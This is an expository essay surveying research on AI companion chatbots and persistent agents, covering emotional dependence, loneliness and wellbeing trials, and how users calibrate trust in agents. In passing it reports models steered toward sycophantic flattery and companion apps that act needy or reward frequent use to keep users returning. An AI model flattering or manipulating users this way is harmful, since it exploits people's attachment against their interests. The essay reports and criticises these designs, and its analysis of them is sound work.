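| How likeable it was, average over the month | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations had finished | +6.0 |
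| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The engagement advantage shrank over the month. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session, a slight drop of roughly three points in total, while ratings of the cooler versions rose by 0.19 points a session. The sadness, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by about two points a week across the whole trial, and rose faster the more relationship-seeking the model was. People's sense that the model understood them declined.

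Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. This could be the start of dependence or the ordinary regret people feel when something they enjoy ends. Participants' future intentions make dependence more plausible, because a single session had no such effect on those intentions a month later. At the end of the trial, 44% of participants also chose to say goodbye to the model, although it took extra time for no extra pay. The odds of doing so were about twice those after a single session, but the researchers had not assigned people to the two studies at random.

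Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking level of 0.5, and the most personal version put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was increasing, with a median of about 0.28 among the 2025 models. Developers commonly tune models on what people prefer in single conversations, which is when relationship-seeking is most appealing, so they could unintentionally end up near the level at which people become most attached.

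### One more case in 23

Averages can hide people whose liking and wanting moved in opposite directions, so Kirk and colleagues estimated a trend in each for every participant. Both rose for 45.2% and both fell for 18.1%, while 13.8% came to like the model more and want it less. The remaining 23.0% came to want it more and like it less, the pattern that suggests dependency. The main classification used only the direction of each trend, so a person whose liking fell slightly counted the same as one whose liking fell sharply.

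The researchers compared versions of the model using the "number needed to harm", an epidemiological measure of how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to have the bad outcome. It equals one divided by the difference in risk between the exposed group and the comparison group. The number was 23 for relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones.

One extra case per 23 people is a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, that implies that roughly 25% of people with the warm versions showed the pattern, against 21% with the cool ones. Most of the cases with the warm versions would apparently have occurred anyway. When the comparison was between warm versions discussing personal matters and cool versions discussing policy, there was one extra case per 11 people, which implies about 27% against 18%.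 The warm, personal combination is also closer to how people use a companion.

"Harm" is a strong word for the pattern, though, because relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional or social health over the four weeks. People felt slightly more cheerful just after talking to the warm versions, but this benefit shrank over the month.

The trial compared AI models with one another, so it can't show how either kind compares with having no model. The classification measures wanting with a single question about sadness. Participants were paid to talk on a timetable, which left little room for bingeing, the behaviour it would be most useful to observe. Besides warmth, the steering increased sycophancy, which means affirming a person's views or choices because they are the person's. Sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% on a benchmark over a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used,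 so some of the effect may come from flattery. The trial also ended when participants lost access to the model, which is when the harm of doing without it would have begun to show.

Giving the model memory made almost no difference to how much participants liked it or how attached they became, which is surprising because memory is central to a persistent agent. Participants could tell whether the model remembered them, scoring its memory at 84 out of 100 with the feature and 33 without. Four weeks of short chats may give a model too little to remember. No trial has tested an agent with much more to remember, such as one that has handled someone's divorce and house move.

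### A month with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe another large trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and for longer if they liked. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. None of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their condition.

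An earlier account of the same trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), instead reported less loneliness and less emotional dependence among voice users than among text users after controlling for time spent. But Fang and colleagues found that people with a voice version chose to spend more time with it. Someone who talks to a voice for half an hour a day may be quite unlike someone who types for that long, so matching them on time undoes some of what random assignment achieved. It is safer to rely on the comparison that doesn't control for time, which found no significant differences.

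The researchers did not assign how heavily people used the chatbot, so the link between heavy use and dependence has several possible explanations. Heavy use may make people dependent, people who are becoming dependent may use the chatbot more, or a bad month may cause both. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. The researchers first measured emotional dependence at the end of week one, so they missed any change in the first few days. Only a minority of the 2,539 people who signed up finished the study, and the results describe only that minority.

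Phang and colleagues also studied everyday use. They ran automatic classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations to detect signs such as affection, requests for support and possible dependence, and followed about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode. Most of these users showed most of the signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth of users, and in more than half of all conversations for a few people. Most users' rates stayed level or fell over time, but a small group's rose.

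OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) acknowledges that an average over all users would hide that small group. A company that wants to find harmful dependence has to follow individuals. Even then, its logs would leave out important changes in their lives away from the agent. The logs might show that a man confides in an agent every night, but not whether he has stopped ringing his brother.

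### How a task turns into a confidence

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) returned to the 28-day trial to examine a question more closely related to crowding out: whether participants would rather confide in another person or an AI about their own lives. They had answered this at the start and end of the trial. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. In the group free to discuss anything, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among those assigned impersonal topics.

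This is consistent with the finding of no significant effects, which concerned four other outcomes. A person can decide that an AI is a good listener without feeling lonelier, seeing less of their friends or struggling to stop using it. The figures from Shi and colleagues also describe change within each group, whereas the original analysis compared the groups with one another at the end. The impersonal group barely changed, so the season or answering the question twice is unlikely to explain the shifts in the other two groups.

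However, the preference question was not one of the trial's four registered main outcomes, so the result should be tested in a new trial before anyone relies on it heavily. It is also a self-report, as Shi and colleagues point out. The assigned topic made no significant difference to how much participants socialised, which suggests that a month of personal conversations changed people's stated preferences more than their behaviour. Shi and colleagues expect behaviour to follow through a process they call path dependence, in which each good experience raises a person's opinion of AI support and makes them more likely to choose an AI again. That is plausible, but the trial was too short to test it.

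They also claim that people often don't set out to get emotional support from an AI. Someone asks for help with a tense email and complains about the colleague who will receive it. Someone drafting an apology mentions the row with a partner, or a patient preparing questions for a doctor admits to being frightened. The model responds kindly, so the person says more. It is available at two in the morning, and confiding in it carries little risk of embarrassment or of burdening a friend. The young person in Manzini and colleagues' example came to confide in a coding tutor in the same way.

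Shi and colleagues cite a US survey in which about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports in which such exchanges made up around 3% of all interactions. The two figures are compatible if many people seek this support occasionally. A persistent agent would have more occasions to offer it than a chatbot, because it could detect events such as the arrival of a solicitor's letter or an approaching anniversary.

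The trial supports only part of this account. The impersonal group's conversations were the most like ordinary tasks, and its members' preferences hardly changed. The open-ended group is better evidence because nobody told its members to bring up their feelings. Working with an AI on tasks does not seem to change whom people want to confide in unless the conversation becomes personal, and the trial doesn't show how often that would have happened without prompting.

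Shi and colleagues want AI systems to notify users when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support. A banner would be badly timed if it appeared while someone was describing a miscarriage, so a weekly summary would be a better place for the notice. They also propose a legal cap on memory between emotionally supportive conversations, arguing that memory speeds up attachment. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives little support to that idea, at least over four weeks, and under a cap Walter would have to explain every evening that his sister is dead.

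### Attachment, addiction or neither

Researchers disagree about whether bonds of this kind amount to attachment or addiction. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots for *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026. According to Dolan, they applied strict definitions, including the four functions of attachment, and concluded that the bonds were meaningful to users but that the studies did not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In one study, 90% of student users of Replika reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the app. These results show that the students valued the app, but not that it made them explore the world more confidently or that they had lost control of their use.

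The review covers a small set of studies, not presented as complete, and the selection had to be reconstructed because the original search records had not survived. It supports the conclusion that evidence is missing better than it would support the conclusion that the bonds are harmless. The trial by Kirk and colleagues measured distress at separation and whether people wished they could discuss problems with the model between sessions, but it did not measure all four functions.

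Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue instead that chatbot use can fit a behavioural addiction framework and may interact with a vulnerability to psychosis, though their viewpoint article draws on early clinical observations. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens the grief and anger of Replika users who lost the app's erotic role-play to withdrawal. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. But people also grieve for dogs and friends, so distress at a loss doesn't distinguish addiction from affection without evidence of lost control or of damage to the rest of the person's life.

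Many dependence questionnaires adapt scales for smartphone or internet addiction and may mix emotional with practical dependence, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. An accountant who feels lost when her agent goes down in the last week of the tax year could score as though she had withdrawal symptoms. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, which uses a dependence scale, warns against automatically treating a score as evidence of addiction or harm. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

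Requirements for agents can cover harm from dependence even when the user has no diagnosis. Someone who calmly lets every friendship lapse, then regrets it when the service closes, has been harmed by dependence without ever losing control.

### What to require of an agent

An agent should be required to do nothing that makes it harder to give up, and to help maintain whatever its user would rely on without it. Part of this is easy to check. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* describes chatbots that unlock new abilities for people who interact more often, and others that act needy so that users feel obliged to return. An evaluator can find such features by not using the agent for a few days and then trying to cancel it.

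Warmth is harder to regulate because making an agent cold could also do damage. Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might increase its emotional distance as a person spends more time with it, and encourage them to see other people. But they also found that, at high levels of daily use, the neutral voice was associated with more problematic use and less socialising than text was. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. An agent that withdraws just as someone comes to need it might well hurt them more than one that is moderately friendly throughout. It seems better to set the level of warmth using ratings that people give after several weeks, and to keep it steady.

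An agent that can act has better ways to help than becoming distant. It can offer to ring Walter's volunteer visitor, find out whether anyone at the cricket club would come and watch a match with him, or remind him that his niece's birthday is on Sunday. He can refuse them all. Evaluators can check whether the agent makes such offers, and whether it makes fewer of them to its heaviest users, as a company paid by the hour of use might prefer.

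Finding out whether a person's dependence has become harmful means asking them, preferably through someone other than the agent. They could say whether they are content to need the agent this much, whom they would turn to if it stopped working, and whether they have fewer such people than they did last year. Those who are willing could also spend a week without it, which would show what they find hard and let them answer away from its influence. Nobody should press Walter to try this, because he already knows what the week would be like and it wouldn't bring him any visitors.

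## Wellbeing: feeling better now and living better later

Wellbeing means how well a person's life goes for them, which can differ from how they feel when a conversation ends. An agent could be making someone's life worse even if they could give it up without much trouble.

Colin is 58 and used to have dinner with three old friends every Thursday. Last autumn he began talking to his agent in the evenings, mostly about military history, and he came to prefer this to the dinners, where one friend complained about his knees and another argued over the bill. He skipped a few Thursdays, and by spring he had stopped going, though there had been no falling-out. He enjoys his evenings more than he did a year ago, but whether his life is going better depends partly on what makes a life go well.

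### Pleasure, preferences and flourishing

Philosophers usually explain wellbeing in one of three ways. It might consist of pleasant experience, so that a life goes better with more enjoyment and less suffering. It might consist of getting what one wants, whether or not that feels pleasant. Or it might consist of flourishing, which means having things that are good for a person in themselves, such as friendship, knowledge and the use of one's abilities.

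If pleasant experience is what counts, Colin seems to have gained, because he has swapped one mixed evening a week for seven enjoyable ones. But his experiences over his whole life count, including later ones. If he falls ill at 70, he may be much more miserable without friends to sit with him. So even someone who thinks that only feelings matter can't tell whether Colin is better off just by asking how he feels at the end of the day.

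His preferences conflict. On any given Thursday he would rather talk to the agent, but he also wants to have these friends when he is old, and he has never decided to give them up. Most defenders of the preference account would give extra weight to the wishes he would keep if he saw where his choices were leading. That probably favours the dinners, though he might see this and still choose the conversations about military history.

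On the flourishing account, he has lost something important even if he never misses it. One of the friends is getting divorced and would have relied on him for support, which the agent will never need from him. But this account also lets outsiders tell a contented man that his life has got worse. People have often said the same to those who prefer books to parties, and they were often wrong. So a requirement for agents shouldn't rest on this account alone.

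These differences affect how to read the evidence, because studies measure different things. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) defines loneliness as an unpleasant gap between the social connection people have and the connection they want. A loneliness score can therefore fall because someone has more connection or because they want less. Colin would probably not score as lonely.

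### Better than what?

Wellbeing, like dependence, needs a counterfactual comparison, which means comparing the person's life with the one they would have had without the agent. Walter, the housebound man whose only confidant is an agent, has the same kind of evenings as Colin, but the conversations replaced a weekly dinner for Colin and some television for Walter.

The right comparison is between Walter's life with the agent and the life he would have had without it. He is 81 and his health is failing, so he may well be worse off next year than he is now, even if the agent helps him. Comparing his evenings with dinner among friends would also be unfair, since nobody is offering him that. But the comparison does have to include what other people would have done. If his niece rings less often because she knows he has something to talk to, the loss of those calls counts against the agent.

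Researchers use a comparison group to approximate that other life, and what they ask that group to do can determine the result. A chatbot may help more than sitting alone but less than spending time with a friend. Both results would be true, but the comparison with sitting alone is more relevant to Walter, and the comparison with a friend is more relevant to Colin.

### Relief within minutes

The strongest evidence that companion chatbots help comes from the shortest experiments. De Freitas and colleagues had people spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot companion or another participant, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with another participant. It rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among those who did nothing, and YouTube made no significant difference.

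Each group had only about 40 to 60 people after the researchers excluded more than half of the recruits, mostly for failing a comprehension check. The results held with those people included. Matching another person is less impressive given that the person was a stranger recruited online and the two had only 15 minutes.

A larger experiment with 1,381 people compared three chatbots built on the same model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal, unemotional assistant. It did not fall significantly with a bot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. The companion's advantage seemed to come mainly from making people feel heard, and less from its conversational skill.

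De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long trial in which one group talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day while another only answered questions about loneliness. Conversations reduced average loneliness scores from 36.6 to 30.7. But over the week, loneliness fell about as fast in the group with no chatbot. That group's scores, 37.1 on the second day and 33.1 on the fifth, were close to the 36.6 that chatbot users averaged before their conversations, so a conversation apparently did little to reduce loneliness the next day.

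A company could truthfully report that its agent makes people less lonely every time they use it, even if those people are no less lonely at the end of the month. Asking them just before a session, or on a day without one, would give a better idea of how lonely they usually are.

### Two and three weeks

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks (UBC Psychology, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*). Some texted another first-year student they did not know. Others texted "Sam", a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in as a caring friend would. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

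Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Sam, the chatbot, did no better than journaling on loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after journaling. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of expressed empathy can't explain the result. Li suggests the reason is that students had no chance to give anything back to Sam, and they did express much less empathy towards it than towards each other.

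There are more ordinary explanations too. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the student pairs met briefly in person before texting. They also attended the same university, so partners could invite each other to things, and a third of these students exchanged contact details at the end. Most participants were not very lonely to begin with.

The researchers found each student a partner, but most lonely people have no one to do that for them. For someone who wouldn't otherwise have a partner, the journal is the more realistic comparison, and the chatbot matched it on loneliness and did better on mood. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC Psychology that AI companions might be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

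The evidence on older people is mixed. *AI-Based Social Connection Interventions of Emerging Categories of Support for Older Adults*, a review of 47 articles, counts twelve studies that reported less loneliness or perceived isolation and eight with non-significant or mixed results. Many of the reviewed systems were robots, including robotic pets, so the count is only limited evidence about conversational agents. It also gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones.

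In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a broader measure of how people feel about their relationships and their place in a community. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

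A trial like this, with about 77 people in each group, would probably miss any difference much smaller than 0.45 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average). Finding no difference therefore makes a large average effect unlikely, but a small one is still quite possible. The much bigger month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, which compared warmer models with colder ones, also found no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

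Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they did not score higher on social health. These users may be describing a real benefit that the scale didn't detect, but their reports are weak evidence that their relationships have improved.

*Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety* reports more hopeful results. New users of the chatbot Luda Lee were less lonely after two weeks and less socially anxious after four. But loneliness also fell among people in the week-long trial who only answered questions about their loneliness, so a decline among users alone doesn't show that the chatbot caused it.

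### A year of companionship

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. People who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more emotionally isolated at the next survey, four months later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

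Dunn's explanation, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that people's general sense of connection is harder to change than their feelings of isolation. This is reasonable, and would mean a year may be too short to see the more serious change. The first result may also be partly noise, since it depends on a single question and an exploratory analysis. Folk told 404 Media that he would not call the pattern a "spiral", because something else in people's lives could be increasing both their loneliness and their chatbot use.

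Evidence from long-term users of companion chatbots is more detailed but less certain. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. About half had used it for more than a year. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

Only 11.8% of these users gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Users who mainly wanted companionship had lower wellbeing than the others. More intensive chatbot use was associated with higher wellbeing overall, but the association was weaker, and possibly absent, for this group.

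People who confide in friends usually have higher wellbeing. Among people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship, however, those more willing to disclose personal matters had lower wellbeing. This association was not statistically significant when researchers identified companion users from people's own descriptions of the relationship, so the finding depends on how one defines a companion user.

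Confiding in a chatbot may not have caused the low wellbeing. The researchers used language models to help them read a sample of donated conversations. Of those with high self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. People in that state have more painful things to disclose, and they would probably have reported low wellbeing whether or not they had told a chatbot.

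The survey doesn't show that chatbots help isolated people like Walter, or that they hurt them more than others. People with small social networks had lower wellbeing on average, but in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the positive link between intensive use and wellbeing was stronger among people with fewer confidants. The link between companionship use and low wellbeing was about as strong for them as for everyone else. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) therefore goes further than the survey supports when it links intense use among people with small social networks to poor wellbeing.

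Most of the same researchers then followed Character.AI users for about a year in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Of the 1,182 people who took part at the start, 439 responded again. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to be intensive users a year later, and intensive users at that point had lower wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link to lower wellbeing.

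This looks a lot like Colin's story, but the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell, let alone that the chatbot caused the fall. Someone who moved to a new town, for example, might have started seeing fewer people before turning to a chatbot. Starting use had no significant direct link to later wellbeing once the researchers controlled for current use. The results could also be different for the 63% of original participants who dropped out, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform.

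Both surveys calculated wellbeing by averaging answers to six questions, which covered life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. Averaging is convenient, but it hides disagreements between the accounts of wellbeing. If Colin felt better most of the time but belonged less to any community, his score could stay the same.

### Two weeks without AI

The best evidence about what AI use displaces comes from having people stop using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

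Productivity, rather than companionship, was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the collected conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore tests whether an assistant that people use for recipes, shopping and work can affect their social lives.

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
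| Feeling supported by other people | +0.10 | not measured |
| How often people met others in person | +0.18 | not measured |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 (not significant) | not measured |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 (not significant) | not measured |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 (not significant) | not measured |
| Emotional state | no significant effect | +0.08 (not significant) |
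| Overall psychological wellbeing | no significant effect | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Feeling competent | no significant effect | +0.18 |
| Feeling autonomous | no significant effect | +0.18 |

The figures are differences between the two groups in standard deviations, adjusted for people's starting levels. The gap in time spent socialising grew over the fortnight, although the average difference was not significant.

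A fall of 0.10 standard deviations in loneliness is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had gone two weeks without AI would be less lonely about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if abstaining made no difference. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3.

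Even so, the result is interesting because it came from ordinary tasks. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas through with colleagues when they would otherwise have asked an AI. Only 7.7% of the written answers about social life explicitly mentioned turning to people instead, while 42.3% reported little or no change. A persistent agent takes over many more errands than a chatbot, so it could remove more of these small reasons to talk to someone, though nobody has tested this yet.

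Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the size of the fall did not vary with daily time spent using it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. Early adopters might equally differ from everyone else, since people chose when to open their accounts.

Everyone in the trial knew whether they were giving up AI for a day or two weeks, and people who expect a break to improve their social lives may report that it did. The researchers gave the comparison group a day without AI partly to reduce this problem. The comparison group was also more likely to miss the final survey (26%, against 14% of those who abstained for two weeks). The two-week group had a better reason to stay, because they could earn a bonus of $80, while the comparison group could earn less than $6.

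Zhao and colleagues admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. That excluded anyone who would have wanted much more, such as a translator who needs AI to meet deadlines or a blind man who uses it to read his post. It would have excluded Walter too. The trial may have included an unusual number of people who already wanted to cut down, and its results may not hold for those who value AI most.

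The payment is also evidence about wellbeing on the preference account. People who ask for money before they will give something up presumably think they are better off with it. A participant might end the fortnight slightly less lonely, in much the same mood as before, and annoyed at having to write every email themselves. Whether the break was good for them depends on how much each of these outcomes matters, which they can judge better than a researcher can.

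### What to require for adults

This evidence doesn't justify limiting how long adults can talk to an agent, because the year-long studies can't establish cause and the trials found small or no effects on average. But it is enough to require companies to stop treating a good mood after a session as proof that an agent improves people's lives.

A company that claims its agent improves wellbeing should have to show it over months, against a comparison group, and report mood, life satisfaction, loneliness and time with other people separately. Software companies often release features gradually, so this needn't be difficult. A company could randomly select half of the users who want a new companion feature, offer it to them now, and offer it to the rest in six months. If the first group felt happier but saw their friends less, the company should publish both results.

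Looking at averages won't protect Colin, but his agent could. During set-up it should ask which people and activities he wants to keep up, and he would probably have named the Thursday dinners. It can see his calendar, so after he missed several dinners in a row it could mention this once and offer to message the others. If he said he was glad to have stopped going, it should drop the subject. Walter would give different answers, and his agent should go on talking to him about the cricket.

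The Association for Psychological Science also describes an experiment in which people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. An agent could help Colin prepare in the same way if he felt awkward about ringing his friends after six months. It could also find him a stranger to text, as the researchers did for the students, provided both people agreed.

### What to require for young people

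In a 2025 survey by Robb and Mann, cited by Zhang and colleagues, about three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. The trials and long surveys described above provide little evidence about teenagers, because nearly all of their participants were adults.

The closest evidence comes from *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, in which students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second of three surveys were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social interaction later, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. The study was short and observational, and a stricter analysis, meant to separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people, failed to produce a result.

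There is still a good case for more caution with children than with adults. A fourteen-year-old is surrounded by possible friends for most of the week, so an agent that takes up her evenings can displace more than Walter's can. She is also still learning how to make up after a quarrel, which takes practice with people who can stay angry. And she has less experience for judging whether the exchange is worth it.

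Before companies market a companion product to young people, they should therefore have to show, in a trial lasting at least a school year, that it does not reduce the time young people spend with friends. Until then, an agent for under-18s could help with homework and answer personal questions, but it should not present itself as a friend or start personal conversations. It should still be willing to listen. A gay teenager in a hostile town may have nobody else to tell, so the agent should not send him away while it looks for a person he could safely talk to.

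## Trust calibration and the ability to check

An agent can be good for someone's life and still make mistakes in the work it does for them. Helen's agent handles about twenty tasks a day. Most are small, such as filing her email, reordering groceries and moving appointments. But about twice a day it does something where a mistake could be serious, such as paying a builder or telling a pharmacy which tablets her mother needs. Helen might as well do the work herself if she has to check all of it, but without any checks her mother could end up with the wrong tablets. She therefore has to decide how far to trust the agent with each kind of task.

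### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defined trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent, whether a machine or another person, expects it to help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and it doesn't always follow from trust. Helen might trust her agent to order a birthday cake but still ring the bakery herself because she likes the baker. She might also let it fill in a tax form, even though she doesn't trust it with the task, because the deadline is midnight.

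In this account, trustworthiness is what the system can do, and calibration is how closely a person's trust matches that capability. People who trust a system beyond its capability tend to misuse it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Too little trust tends to keep people from using a system that would help them, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers.

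People who are suspicious by nature don't necessarily calibrate their trust well. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for other participants. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using.

People also base their trust on how a system works and why its designers built it. Helen can see some of what her agent has done, but she can't inspect how it works, and its purpose depends on a company whose interests may differ from hers. She may also trust it because she has grown fond of it, though her fondness isn't evidence that it ordered the right tablets.

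### Why one level of trust is not enough

Suppose Helen's agent gets 99% of its eighteen routine tasks right each day, and 90% of its two consequential ones, such as payments. Its overall accuracy is 98.1%. Helen could know that figure and still trust the agent far too much with payments. She would lack what Lee and See call functional specificity, which means trusting each function of a system according to what that function can do. The agent's error rate is ten times as high on consequential tasks as on routine ones, a gap that is easy to underrate when comparing 99% with 90%.

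Users also need to reassess their trust when the model changes. Helen's year of experience is evidence about the model she has been using. If the company replaces it, the new one may be better on average but worse at pharmacy orders, so she should check the consequential tasks closely again for a while. She will know to do that only if somebody tells her about the change. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of people who use language models, names the effect of software updates on trust as a question for future research.

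Companies could make this easier by publishing an agent's accuracy for each kind of task and each model version. A single overall score would hide the differences between tasks and versions, which Helen most needs to know.

### Where to spend the checks

At these rates, the agent makes 0.18 routine errors and 0.20 consequential ones a day, or 0.38 in all. Over 30 days that comes to 11.4 errors, six of them consequential. The table shows how many Helen would miss under different ways of checking, assuming a check always finds the error.

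| What Helen checks | Checks in 30 days | Routine errors missed | Consequential errors missed | All errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random half of all tasks | 300 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| A random 5% of all tasks | 30 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| Only the two consequential tasks each day | 60 | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| A random 5%, with an agent that makes half as many errors | 30 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 5.4 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

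Checking the two consequential tasks takes a fifth of the effort of checking a random half and leaves slightly fewer errors, all of them routine. The improved agent in the last row leaves the same total, but nearly three of its errors would be in tasks such as payments and prescriptions. Helen would therefore have been safer with the old agent and two checks a day, even though the company could truthfully say it had halved its error rate.

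The calculation depends on Helen knowing in advance which tasks could cause serious harm if done wrong. Even a routine task like filing email can do so if the agent puts a letter from the hospital in with the newsletters. She could ask the agent to sort its tasks by how serious an error would be, but then she would have to check the sorting.

It also assumes that her checks find every error. If they found only half of the errors in the tasks she looked at, checking both consequential tasks would leave 8.4 errors a month, three of them consequential. Missing that many is quite realistic, because if she only glances at a payment, she may notice a wrong amount but miss a wrong account number.

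Helen also learns very little from light checking. If she checks a random 5% of these tasks, she will find 0.57 errors a month on average, with a better than even chance of finding none. Only about three of her thirty checks would be of consequential tasks, so she would know almost nothing about how well the agent handles them, even if a month without errors made her feel that she had tested it.

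### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people adjust to an assistant's track record. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, that had instructions to argue for a particular answer.

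In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time (the "helpful" version), half the time ("mixed") or never ("unhelpful"). In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

| Experiment and final question | Feedback? | Followed helpful model | Followed mixed model | Followed unhelpful model |
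|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant was confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: participant was confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: participant was confident, and correct about half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People who got feedback learned from it. In the third experiment, 67% followed the helpful model on the final question and 21% followed the unhelpful one. Without feedback, 38% followed the helpful model and 48% followed the unhelpful one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

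In that experiment, however, the final argument was always for a false answer. The 67% gave up a correct answer they had been very confident about because a model that had been right four times out of four told them otherwise. Their trust was reasonable given that record. But Helen's agent will build up a similar record, and sooner or later it will be wrong about something important. Feedback that protects people from a bad assistant may therefore leave them more exposed to a good assistant's occasional errors.

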